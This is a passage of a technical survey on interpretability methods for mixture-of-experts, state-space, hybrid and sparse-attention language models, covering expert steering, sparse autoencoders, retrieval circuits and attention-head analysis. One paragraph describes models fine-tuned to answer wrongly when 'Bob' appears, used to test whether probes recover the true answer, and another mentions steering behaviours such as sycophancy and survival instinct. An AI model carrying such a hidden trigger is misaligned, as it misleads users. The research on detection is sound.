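Engineers can also steer a mixture-of-experts model through its router. SteerMoE (2025) compares how often each expert runs on texts that show a behaviour and on texts that do not, then switches the experts associated with the behaviour on or off. Dense models have no equivalent control, so the architecture makes a new tool possible, much as CLIP's shared space for images and captions did in vision.

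*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) applies a gentler version to languages. It finds experts that the model uses heavily for English or Chinese and raises their logits in the middle layers while the model works in another language, such as Bengali or Swahili. The increase is larger for experts that are more strongly linked to English or Chinese and for those the router already favoured on that input, so the router still influences which experts are used.

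Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, distinguished two kinds of experts worth adjusting. A *domain expert* is one that the model uses often and with high certainty on a given kind of text. They score this as

$$\text{score}_i(D) = (1 - H_i(D)) \cdot A_i(D),$$

where $A_i(D)$ is how often expert $i$ runs on domain $D$ and $H_i(D)$ is an entropy that measures how uncertain the router is about it. A *driver expert* is one whose routing logit has a large effect on the output: they perturb the logit and measure the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. Driver experts were most common in the middle layers of all three models tested (Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE).

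Multiplying the logits of these experts by a factor such as 1.2 raised accuracy by an average of 2.08% for domain experts and 3.00% for driver experts. Weakening them had a larger effect. On a test of recognising emotions in dialogue, DeepSeek-MoE's accuracy rose from 60.8% to 62.4% when its domain experts were strengthened, but fell to 55.6% when they were weakened and to 51.5% when its driver experts were weakened. These experts clearly affect the output, but strengthening them improved only slightly on the trained router's own weighting.

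Zhang and colleagues object to switching experts on or off because doing so overrides the model's routing for the given input, which may damage unrelated abilities. If an expert has several functions, forcing it to run activates all of them. How serious this is depends on what a typical expert does.

### What experts specialise in

Researchers have disagreed for years about what the experts in these models specialize in. Some report experts for broad subjects such as biology or code, and others report experts that respond to particular tokens or bits of syntax. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts instead specialize in narrow tasks.

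Herbst and colleagues began with single neurons, the individual values in the hidden layer of an expert or a dense MLP. Many neurons in dense models are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. To measure this, the researchers trained probes for 58 concepts on 12 models but let each probe use only the $k$ neurons that best separated texts with and without the concept. One neuron was often nearly enough in MoE models, while probes on dense models needed more. The difference was larger for MoE models that run a smaller fraction of their experts. Neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6% of its experts, were less polysemantic than those in Mixtral, which runs 25%.

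Part of this advantage may come from the method. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues kept the best result from any expert in any layer, while a dense model has only one MLP per layer to choose from. They also tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted. Comparing OLMoE, which uses one billion of its seven billion parameters at a time, with the dense OLMo-7B makes total size an unlikely explanation, but both of these differences remain in that comparison.

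They then analyzed each expert as a whole. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which its weighted output $g_i(x)\,\|E_i(x)\|$ was largest and asked a language model to describe in one sentence what the expert does. Another language model used the description to try to distinguish new passages where that expert was active from passages where other experts were. Most descriptions had F1 scores above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. One expert in OLMoE completes chemical names after endings such as "amine", and another closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. An expert in a late layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B deals with the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

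The team also had a language model write sentences for 30 OLMoE experts using only the experts' descriptions, then checked the sentences by hand. For an expert said to complete idioms, a sentence might be "We need to address the elephant in the room", with the expert expected to act at "the" and promote "room". In most cases, the expert was among the top eight contributors to the target word in its layer. In 80% of cases, the expert did not run on sentences written for other experts. However, attribution shows only that the expert contributed towards the target word. Switching the expert off would show whether the prediction depended on it.

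Another argument for narrow tasks relies on a measure that would rise for almost any expert. Herbst and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words each expert promotes depart from the layer's average. The departure was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as evidence that late experts specialise narrowly. But when the small clusters fit inside the large ones, dividing the words more finely can't lower this measure and will usually raise it, however broad the expert's task.

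Hu and colleagues' results fit the narrow-task account reasonably well. Most experts in their three models showed little preference among emotional dialogue, general knowledge and mathematics, as one would expect if each expert handles a small job needed in all kinds of text. However, *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) cites a paper from the same year whose title calls expert specialisation a myth and attributes routing to geometry.

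The familiar finding that single neurons are poor units of study in dense models may therefore not hold equally for MoE models. Expert numbers are as arbitrary as the channel numbers of InceptionV1, so a catalogue of OLMoE's experts doesn't show which expert does what in Qwen.

### Sparse autoencoders on MoE models

The recipe for sparse autoencoders also transfers without structural changes if researchers apply it to the residual stream. *Qwen-Scope*, released in May 2026, covers all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and all 40 layers of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as well as five dense models. Each MoE model has two sets of dictionaries, one with about 32,000 features per layer and one with about 128,000.

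Such a dictionary takes more compute when the residual stream is wider, and MoE models have narrow streams for their size. Qwen3-30B-A3B has the same stream width as the dense Qwen3-1.7B, so a dictionary with 32,000 features has the same dimensions for both, although Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 18 times as many parameters. That dictionary may capture less of what the larger model represents. The larger dictionaries allow for this by having 64 features for each dimension of the stream instead of 16.

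A dictionary on the stream says nothing directly about experts, but the router's simplicity gives a way to connect them. If the autoencoder reconstructs an activation as $\hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$, then, leaving normalisation aside, the logits are

$$R\hat{h} = (RW_d)f + Rb_d.$$

Each entry of $RW_d$ measures how strongly one feature pushes the model towards one expert. Before steering with a feature, an engineer could use this matrix to see which experts the push would favour. The reconstruction error would also change the logits slightly, which could change which expert is chosen when two experts' scores are close.

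### Designs that make routing readable

If sparse routing already makes neurons easier to interpret, a model designed for interpretability might do better. Monet builds sparse dictionary learning into MoE training, and MoE-X encourages sparse activity inside the experts. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) changes where the experts write their outputs.

In a standard MoE layer, every expert that runs adds a full-width vector, so the outputs overlap. In one alternative design, each expert reads the whole stream but writes only to its own coordinates. The study's largest model has 768 experts per layer and a stream of 768 numbers, so each expert controls exactly one coordinate. A language model described each coordinate of the layer's output from passages where that coordinate was highly active, and the team scored how much better the description fitted that coordinate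 than others.

| Model | Readability of its coordinates | Readability of a sparse autoencoder's features | Prediction loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.375 | 0.489 | 2.452 |
| Standard MoE | 0.268 | – | 2.22 |
| Separate coordinates | 0.523 | 0.556 | 2.417 |

The new design's own coordinates were about as readable as features that an autoencoder extracted from the dense model. But a developer who wants the best predictions would choose the standard MoE. It outperforms the new design by more than five times as much as the new design outperforms the dense model. The standard MoE also has more parameters (364 million against 274 million) and uses slightly more computation per token.

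The standard MoE's low score is compatible with Herbst and colleagues' finding that MoE neurons are easier to read than dense ones, because the two studies measured different places. Herbst and colleagues looked at neurons inside an expert, before its output. Mankash and colleagues looked at the summed output, where the contributions of 38 experts interfere with one another, so it can be hard to read even when the neurons inside each expert are not.

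Readable coordinates also made simple steering possible. Given "A right angle is 90", the model predicts "degrees". The team copied the values of seven coordinates active on that prompt into "A rectangle has four", and the prediction changed from "sides" to "degrees". In another test, the team used 15 coordinates to detect hazardous requests and a stored pattern of seven to push the model towards refusing. The next token began a refusal for 99 of 100 hazardous requests and nine of 100 harmless ones. With the same procedure, the dense model began a refusal for two hazardous requests and no harmless ones.

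Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, instead made each expert as small as possible. Each layer has 1,024 experts, and each expert reads along one direction in the residual stream and writes along one, much like a single feature in a sparse autoencoder. The router reduces the stream to 64 numbers, then picks the experts whose positions lie closest. It can therefore respond to only 64 of the stream's 1,024 dimensions despite the number of experts, which would leave plenty of room for a null-space projection.

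The paper's inspection of all 8,192 of these experts found that about 15% were clear specialists and 65% were moderately polysemantic. These results seem to contradict its claim that the experts are monosemantic by construction, meaning that each has a single meaning. Each expert writes along one direction, but that doesn't guarantee that the direction stands for one concept.

The clear specialists did have causal effects. Steering the router towards an expert for words such as "before" and "after" raised the probability of time words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. Blocking an expert for places lowered the probability of place words by 23%, while blocking random experts had no effect. Blocking the chosen experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" also did almost nothing, because the model rarely used them on the test prompts. Steering towards two experts at once worked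 well if they were in different layers, but experts in the same layer interfered with each other, and the effect on time words fell from 567% to 41%. Steering was about as strong with an ordinary linear router, so the special design is not needed to control experts. It mainly makes them easier to find.

### How large are the models that researchers have tested?

These studies tested models much smaller than the largest MoE models. The largest model in both RARE and Hu and colleagues' study is Mixtral, with 46.7 billion parameters. The largest in *Qwen-Scope* has 35 billion, and the two designs with readable routing have at most 274 million. Herbst and colleagues lacked the memory to include DeepSeek-V3, which has 256 routed experts per layer, but they expect their findings to hold there because its routing is similarly sparse. That is plausible for the neurons but less certain for steering,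 because a small push has more opportunities to change the route in a deeper model with more experts.

Zhao and colleagues ablated the residual streams of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is six times the size of Mixtral, so outside researchers can intervene in a model of that size. They did not intervene on the experts. A steering method for this model would have to handle changing routes and several residual streams together, and RARE assumes a single stream.

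The tools that need the least compute will probably reach the largest models first. A probe needs only activations from a running model, and a projection needs only the router's weights, which are a tiny part of the model. Circuit tracing takes far more compute. Barez and colleagues report that training *cross-layer transcoders*, sparse networks that stand in for a model's MLPs so that researchers can trace circuits, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with nine billion parameters. They consider this approach currently intractable for frontier models, even without the extra paths that routing creates.

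## Do the tools work on state-space and hybrid models?

Mixture-of-experts models keep the transformer's attention, but *state-space models* (SSMs) replace it with recurrent layers. These layers summarise the text so far in a fixed-size state, so SSMs need less computation to process long texts. Mamba, the best-known SSM, appeared in December 2023, and the first broad test of interpretability tools on it appeared in April 2024. *Hybrid models* keep a few attention layers among many recurrent ones. Two early hybrids, Jamba and RecurrentGemma, appeared in 2024, and studies of what each kind of layer does in them began to appear in 2025.

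### How a recurrent layer resembles attention

An attention layer stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. A recurrent layer instead updates one state:

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$ and $y_t$ is its output. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, $B_t$ sets how it adds the new input, and $C_t$ sets what it reads out from the state. In Mamba, all three depend on the current token.

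Substituting each state into the next gives the third output in terms of the inputs alone:

$$y_3 = C_3A_3A_2B_1\,x_1 + C_3A_3B_2\,x_2 + C_3B_3\,x_3.$$

Like attention, this is a weighted sum over the tokens so far. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at zero, with $A_2 = 0.5$, $A_3 = 0.8$, $B = (1, -0.5, 1)$ and $C = (1, 1, 2)$. The weights are then:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
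|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Output 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | – |
| Output 3 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 2 |

With inputs 3, 1 and 1, the state goes from 3 to 1 to 1.8, and the last output is 3.6. The bottom row gives the same answer: 0.8 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3.6. This table is the layer's *implicit attention matrix*, which a researcher can compute even though the model never does. Its weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so averaging several such matrices can cancel out real effects. The matrix also leaves out a Mamba layer's short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens before the recurrence, and its gate, which rescales the output.

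The layer no longer stores the individual tokens. If the first two inputs had been 2 and 0, the state after the second token would also have been 1, and the layer could not have distinguished the two sequences later. An attention layer would still have stored both tokens. Real states hold many more numbers, but a text of any length has to fit into them.

In newer designs, the layer's state is a matrix that works as an associative memory. Such layers are also called linear attention. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) describes how each token in Mamba-2 writes a value under a key, and a later token retrieves the values whose keys match its query. All the writes share one matrix, so the layer has no separate list of keys to inspect. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen3.5, also partly erases what the matrix held under a key before writing under that key again.

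State-space and hybrid models keep the residual stream between layers. Recurrent layers read from it and add to it as attention layers do, so probes, lenses, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders attach in the usual place. All the information in the recurrent state also passed through the stream at some earlier token, so a probe that reads every position has a chance to detect it. A probe on the last token alone can miss information that the state holds but the model has not yet used.

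### The first test on recurrent models

Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose reproduced three transformer results on Mamba and RWKV in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024).

To test steering first, they fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size pretrained on the same text, on the same chat data. They then used multiple-choice questions to build difference-of-means vectors for seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and survival instinct. At the best layer, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. Sycophancy barely changed in either model. RWKV-v5 7B also responded less than Llama-2-7B-chat on some behaviours, but more predictably, since stronger steering sometimes had a weaker effect on Llama. The comparison between Mamba and BTLM is fairer because only those two models shared their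 training data.

The team also steered through the state, which is not possible in a transformer. The method is the same, but with the average state in place of the average activation. They added a vector for "French rather than English" to RWKV's state once, at the last token before the answer, and the model wrote its story about dogs in French. Ordinary steering adds its vector at every token the model generates, but a recurrent layer carries a single edit forward. Steering through the stream and the state together was only slightly stronger than steering through one of them, perhaps because changing the stream already changes the state. The team had expected the compressed state to make recurrent models easier to steer than transformers, but the comparison with BTLM gave no sign of that.

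The tuned lens transferred well. In Mamba and RWKV-v4, it predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as in transformers. In Mamba's earliest layers, both lenses decoded the input token rather than predicting the next one. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba using the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end. Transformers can share the matrix too, so this reflects a design choice in the models tested and has little to do with recurrence.

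For the third test, they fine-tuned models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes on easy questions that mentioned "Alice" and tested whether the probes could still recover the right answer on hard questions that mentioned "Bob". Difference-of-means probes reached an average AUROC of 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM, where 0.5 is chance. Scores ranged from 0.98 on a sentiment task to about 0.5 on two arithmetic tasks. A detector that flagged the "Bob" prompts as anomalous did slightly worse on Mamba than on BTLM.

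Paulo and colleagues rebuilt every tool on the new models, so all of these are method transfers. Two findings also transferred: predictions form gradually with depth, and a model can represent the right answer while giving a wrong one. They left the study of circuits for later work.

### Features and circuits in Mamba

If Mamba represents text much as a transformer does, a catalogue of features from one should help researchers understand the other. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested for this similarity in *Towards Universality*, using sparse autoencoders on the transformer Pythia-160M and on Mamba-130M. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens.

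The correlation averaged 0.68. As a baseline, the same search on a second Pythia trained from a different random seed averaged 0.73. Between two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia, the average was 0.81. Replacing the architecture lowered the match by only about 0.04 more than retraining the same architecture did. Individual neurons matched much worse, at 0.29. The best matches tended to be at the same relative depth in both networks.

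The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those for a single punctuation mark. Complex features often shared a theme but responded most strongly to different examples, which lowers their correlation. Wang and colleagues therefore could not identify any feature unique to one architecture. They also note that autoencoders find only some of a model's features, so rarer features might differ more.

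Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report even closer agreement, with 99.98% of Mamba-130M's features "aligned" with a feature in Pythia-70M. They measured Jaccard overlap, the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is, and counted an overlap above 0.35 as aligned. They chose that threshold after seeing the range of overlaps, the highest of which was only 0.41.

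They also leave a random baseline to future work, and the result is hard to judge without one. Two unrelated features that are each active on a share $p$ of all tokens have an expected overlap of about

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}.$$

If $p$ is 1%, the overlap expected by chance is 0.005, and an overlap of 0.35 would be impressive. If $p$ is 50%, chance alone gives 0.33. The dictionaries also differ in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia, and the larger one offers more candidates for each match. This imbalance could also explain why Nagaraj and colleagues found a Mamba feature that combined web-address slashes, hyphens and foreign words, while its Pythia counterpart responded only to times in tables. A smaller dictionary has to put more into each feature. They acknowledge the imbalance but suspect that the recurrent state is the cause. Wang and colleagues'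 study is stronger evidence because it used dictionaries of equal size and compared the result with a retrained model.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the induction circuit. In a transformer, this circuit uses previous-token and induction heads to complete "Harry" with "Potter" if "Harry Potter" appeared earlier. Mamba has no such heads, so the team used *path patching*, a form of activation patching that replaces the signal along one route. The important state was in layer 17 of 24, where the convolution combined "Harry" and "Potter" and wrote the pair into the state, so the model could retrieve it when "Harry" appeared again.

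However, the write happened one token late, at the word after "Potter". Patching the input to the recurrence at "Potter" had little effect. Wang and colleagues call this the *off-by-one* pattern and do not know why Mamba learns it. They saw it again in a preliminary look at completing sentences about Mary and John, a task that an earlier study had also traced in Mamba. The method and the general algorithm transferred, but the list of components and their positions did not. A researcher who assumed that information about a token enters memory at that token could wrongly conclude that Mamba has no such circuit.

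The evidence on where Mamba stores facts is weaker. Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, disrupted parts of Mamba whose activity varies strongly with how much each token updates the state. Perplexity on factual prompts rose by 46% to 475%, depending on the type of fact. In GPT-2, a similar disruption lowered perplexity on seven of nine types, which suggests that it missed where GPT-2 stores facts. The contrast is therefore weak evidence of how the two architectures differ.

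The same parts of Mamba are also the basis of a steering method. The team measured how each layer's computation is distributed across its parameters to find a layer that seemed to be an information bottleneck, which was layer 20 in Mamba-130M. They then multiplied selected activations in that layer by 2 or 5. This raised scores on six benchmarks by an average of 8.27%, without tuning for each task. The conference abstract reports five models, while the full paper reports seven. The method selects 668 of Mamba-130M's 768 candidate activations, so it is closer to amplifying a whole layer than to adjusting a narrow bottleneck. It also targets general performance, so it does not show that engineers can control a particular behaviour this way.

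### Which layers of a hybrid look things up?

Pure recurrent models struggle to retrieve exact details from a long text, and hybrids keep some attention layers mainly to make up for this. The layouts vary:

| Model | Recurrent layer | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| RecurrentGemma-9B | Vector state | One after every two recurrent layers (12 of 38), each limited to the last 2,048 tokens |
| Jamba-Mini-1.6 | Mamba | One in every eight layers (4 of 32) |
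| Nemotron-H | Mamba-2 | 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens |
| Granite-4.0-H, 1B and 7B | Mamba-2 | 4 of 40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Gated DeltaNet | One after every three recurrent layers (8 of 32) |

The mix of layer types in hybrid models made no measurable difference to Sadeghi and Becker's tools on the residual stream, but it matters when choosing which components to study.

In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off attention heads in Jamba and two sizes of RecurrentGemma, then asked the models to find a sentence hidden in irrelevant text. With every attention head off, accuracy fell to zero in all three models. Repeating the context, which is meant to help recurrent models, did not restore it. In Jamba, keeping five of the 32 heads in each attention layer was enough for nearly perfect retrieval. That version lost only six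 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the version with no attention lost about 42. Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention, not on the recurrent layers.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that steering also had its main effect through the attention layers in two hybrids, both for facts learned in training and for facts in the prompt.

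But a score of zero after an ablation shows only that retrieval needs the removed part. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) ran the reverse experiment on Qwen3.5-9B in *Who Asks, Who Answers*. They gave it eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key. Removing the output of the first three recurrent layers lowered accuracy from 100% to 1%, even though every attention layer was intact. By Michalak and Abreu's reasoning, this would mean that only the recurrent layers perform retrieval. But the same ablation raised perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 1,059, so it damaged far more than retrieval.

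Transplanting activations between prompts was more informative. Layer 19 is the first attention layer to look up the answer, and three recurrent layers come just before it. Zeng and colleagues took the output of those three layers at the last token of one prompt and inserted it into the model's run on another prompt, which had the same pairs but asked about a different key. In 99% of cases, the model answered the first prompt's question. Transplanting any other recurrent block had no effect. So these three layers determine which key to look up, and attention then retrieves the answer. Ablation would not have revealed this, because later attention layers compensated for the missing layers and the model still answered correctly.

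The division of labour also holds in Granite, which uses Mamba-2 instead of Gated DeltaNet. When the team replaced the corresponding layers in Granite with Qwen's, retrieval accuracy recovered to 92–94% without any change to either model's weights. Both the finding and a working part of the network therefore transferred between two kinds of recurrent layer. The circuit's exact location is less stable, because in larger Qwen3.5 models it spans several recurrent blocks, each followed by its own attention layer.

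Kale and colleagues found something similar with two-step questions. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model asked where the ball is must first identify Alice and then look up her location. They copied the residual stream at the last token from one story into another that places Alice somewhere else. When they did this just before Nemotron-H's last attention layer, the copied vector pushed the model towards Alice's location in the story it was copied into, so the vector still carried her name rather than an answer. After that layer, it pushed the model towards the answer from the story it came from. Attention layers accounted for 95% of this conversion from name to location on one version of the task, and eight heads in the last attention layer reproduced nearly all of the effect. Ordinary activation patching was enough to show this, as it would be in a transformer.

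They then tested the recurrent layers after the last attention layer by replacing those layers' memories with ones from a story in which Alice and Bob had exchanged places. In four of seven hybrids, this shifted the odds towards Alice's new location by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. The top answer usually stayed the same because attention had already given it a large lead. When they left out the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, replacing the memories changed the top answer in up to 22% more of the stories.

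So recurrent layers in some hybrids can retrieve facts from their own memory, and Michalak and Abreu's claim is too broad. It may still be right for the models they tested. RecurrentGemma-9B, which appears in both studies, showed no such retrieval, and its state has no keys for a query to match. But architecture alone does not determine whether a hybrid retrieves facts this way, and a finding about one hybrid may not hold even for a model derived from it. NVIDIA made Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 by pruning and distilling a 12-billion-parameter model, and the smaller model reads from its late memory while the larger one does not.

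### Can a tool read the state itself?

Swapping a whole memory shows that the state matters but not how it represents information. A sparse autoencoder for the state could reveal that, and *WriteSAE* (Young, May 2026) introduces one for Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7.

In Gated DeltaNet, each token adds a matrix $k_t v_t^\top$, the product of a key and a value, to the state. Young gives every autoencoder feature the same form, which takes 256 numbers per feature instead of 16,384. An ordinary autoencoder could treat the state as one long list of numbers, but its features would not have the form of the model's writes. Because Young's features do, it is possible to replace the model's own write at one token with a feature and measure how much the next-token probabilities change.

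In Qwen3.5-0.8B, replacing the write with the feature disturbed the output less than deleting the write did at 92.4% of the positions tested. In layer 9, the median KL divergence was 0.40 with the feature, 1.09 with the write deleted and 2.02 with a random feature. Beating deletion is a modest standard, and a perfect replacement would have a divergence of zero. The same test succeeded at 88.1% of positions in a small Mamba-2 model.

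Young also derived a formula for how much a write will raise a token's score. It multiplies three factors: the share of the write that survives later forgetting, the write's match with the later query, and its match with the token's row in the unembedding matrix. For eight selected features, the formula closely predicted the measured changes, with a median $R^2$ of 0.98. In a broader test of 2,000 single writes, it predicted the direction of the change correctly 84.6% of the time, but the predicted and actual sizes correlated at only 0.16.

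Young also used the formula to steer the model. Young chose target words that the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th and wrote their directions into the state at three consecutive tokens, at three times the strength of a normal write. The words then appeared in every 20-token continuation, up from a third. Across all types of target, the rate rose only from 8% to 25%, and words unrelated to the context never appeared. Paulo and colleagues had steered through the state two years earlier, although Young believes this is the first steering intervention on the memory of such a layer. Young's new contribution is choosing a single write by calculation instead of averaging whole states.

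Several failures show how far this tool is from the autoencoders that researchers use on the residual stream:

- Only 316 of the 2,048 features in the main dictionary were ever active on the validation text.
- Fewer than 1% of features reappeared when Young retrained the dictionary from another random seed.
- In one layer of Qwen3.5-4B, features beat deletion only 48% of the time, about chance, although the dictionary reconstructed the state better than the one for the smaller model.
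- The formula and the steering method both failed on Mamba-2.

The failure on the 4-billion-parameter model is the most worrying for larger models, because it means that features can reconstruct a model's writes well and still fail to replace them. The result on Mamba-2 may be partly due to the dictionary's design. Young treats Mamba-2's write as a vector and gives the features the same form, but Kale and colleagues describe the write as a product of a key and a value, like Gated DeltaNet's. Features built as key-value products might fit it better.

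There is one hint that a finished dictionary can transfer. Young reports that the dictionary worked without retraining on Qwen3.5-4B, in a different layer. Strengthening features linked to sentence boundaries there cut line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens. Young chose how much to strengthen them after trying several levels, and a similar attempt with capitalised words in another layer had no effect.

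Hybrid models are still much easier to interpret through the residual stream than through their recurrent memory. *Qwen-Scope*'s dictionaries cover every layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, while Young's main results come from single heads in three layers of a model with 0.8 billion parameters. Researchers can replace a recurrent layer's whole memory and measure the effect, but they cannot yet reliably list what that memory contains.

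## Can attention heads still be read under compressed, sparse or million-token attention?

The few attention layers in a hybrid model do most of its exact lookups, and researchers have well-developed methods for studying such layers one head at a time. But developers have been changing attention, because the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. Newer models share keys between heads, compress them or skip most of the text. Probes and steering vectors still attach to the residual stream, but the methods for studying heads are more likely to fail because they depend on how attention works.

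### How researchers study a head

For each token $t$, a head computes a query, and it compares this query with the keys of all tokens $s$ up to $t$:

$$q_t = W_Q h_t, \quad k_s = W_K h_s, \quad v_s = W_V h_s, \quad a_{t,s} = \text{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t^\top k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \quad \text{output}_t = W_O\sum_s a_{t,s}\,v_s.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query vector. Researchers can inspect the *attention pattern*, the table of weights $a_{t,s}$, to see where the head attends. They can *ablate* the head by replacing its output with zeros or an average, then measure what the model gets wrong. They can also multiply the head's weight matrices together without running any text, because

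$$q_t^\top k_s = h_t^\top(W_Q^\top W_K)\,h_s, \qquad W_O v_s = (W_O W_V)\,h_s.$$

The query-key product $W_Q^\top W_K$ determines which tokens the head attends to. The output-value product $W_O W_V$ determines what the head adds to the residual stream from those tokens. Most models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the effective query-key product changes with the distance between two tokens.

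In an induction head, the attention pattern shows the second "Harry" attending to the earlier "Potter". The output-value product raises the score of whichever token the head attends to. Ablating the head makes the model worse at continuing repeated text.

*Retrieval heads* also copy, but from anywhere in a long text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence (the needle) in 1,000 to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model about it. They counted a copy whenever the token a head attended to most was in the needle and was also the token the model was writing. If $g$ is the set of tokens a head copied and $k$ is the needle, then

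$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|g \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

In about 600 tests per model, only 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1. Masking the top 50, about 5% of all heads, lowered every model's needle score below 50, while masking 50 random heads did much less damage. With its retrieval heads masked, a model still wrote fluently but made up the answer.

The finding held in all four model families that Wu and colleagues tested, but a list of heads made for one model transferred only to closely related models. Scores in a base model and its variants had a correlation above 0.8, even when the variant had a longer context (80,000 tokens instead of 4,000) or was a mixture-of-experts model. Between families, the correlation was below 0.1. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses the score to improve long-context models.

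### Shared keys and rebuilt keys

Grouped-query attention, which dates from 2023, shares keys and values among heads, but this changes little about how heads can be read. Each head keeps its own queries and therefore its own attention pattern, and a researcher can still ablate it alone and calculate its two matrix products. Only interventions on keys and values change, because they now affect every head in the group, which in MiniCPM4-8B means 16 heads. Wu and colleagues' method had already transferred to grouped heads by April 2024, since the models they tested included Mistral-7B, which uses them. Usama and Chang's ablation results suggest that how much one head matters may still differ, but their evidence is thin.

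*Multi-head latent attention*, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, goes further. The model stores one compressed vector per token, and every head rebuilds its keys and values from it. Position has its own small key. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) gives the attention weights as

$$a_{t,s} = \text{softmax}_s\Big(\lambda\big[\,q_t^{\text{content}\top} c_s + q_t^{\text{pos}\top} k_s^{\text{pos}}\big]\Big),$$

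where $c_s$ is the compressed vector and $\lambda$ is a constant. Since $c_s$ is a matrix times $h_s$ (leaving normalisation aside), the content term still has a query-key product. It is even easier to analyse than usual, because it is the same at every distance. But a researcher must check the position term too, since it can outweigh the content term. Patterns and ablation work as before. Patching $c_s$ is a blunt intervention, because it changes the keys and values of every head in the layer.

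### A separate component that picks the tokens

DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which appeared in September 2025, adds a new object to study. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small *lightning indexer* scores every earlier token before the main attention runs:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}\big(q^I_{t,j}{}^{\!\top} k^I_s\big).$$

The index $j$ runs over the indexer's own few heads. All the main heads in the layer then attend only to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens.

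The attention pattern is harder to read when an indexer selects the tokens, because a weight of zero can mean either that the head's query and key did not match or that the indexer left the token out. The head's query-key product does not show which. A patch or steering vector can also change which tokens later indexers select, just as it can change which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses. In both cases, freezing the original selection separates the intervention's direct effect from the effect of the changed selection.

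The way developers train the indexer limits how much a pattern can omit. *IndexCache* (2026) explains that they first train it alone to match the layer's ordinary attention, combined over all heads. Suppose a layer has 128 heads, the indexer selects 2,048 tokens, and the match is perfect. The combined weights sum to one, so fewer than 2,048 tokens can each have a share above 1/2,048, and the indexer selects all of them. A token exceeds that share if any one head gives it more than 128/2,048, or 6.25%, of its attention, so the indexer can omit only tokens that every head attends to weakly. Real indexers only approximate this match, so large omissions remain possible.

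*Dynamic Sparse Attention* (2026) trained indexers for four frozen Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to study which tokens the indexers select. Because the models are frozen, researchers can compare the same heads with and without the indexer.

The evidence on accuracy is reassuring, but it comes from one task on which DeepSeek-V3.2 is near the maximum score. *Lost in a Few Heads* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gave the model a needle-in-a-haystack test in which the haystack consisted entirely of look-alike needles. At 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, the model scored 100% each time when its indexer selected the tokens to attend to, and 100%, 100% and 98% when every token was selected.

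### Heads that cannot reach the token they would use

Other models select whole blocks of tokens, which takes less compute but can leave out the token a head needs. Zhang and Chen studied models derived from MiniCPM4-8B, most of which score a block by the average of its keys. On the look-alike task, MiniCPM4.1-8B scored 54.1% at 64,000 tokens, compared with 97.1% with full attention. Selecting the same number of blocks by their true attention weights raised the score to 97.5%, so the model had been selecting enough blocks but the wrong ones.

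Averaging causes the problem. Suppose the needle's key has a logit $\Delta$ above its neighbours in a block of $L$ tokens, and every key in a competing block has a logit $\delta$ above that baseline. True attention ranks the needle's block first if

$$\Delta > \delta + \log L,$$

but an average over $w$ keys ranks the competitor first if $\Delta < w\delta$. With this selector's values, $L = 64$ and $w = 32$, and with $\delta = 1$, averaging loses every needle with $\Delta$ between about 5.2 and 32.

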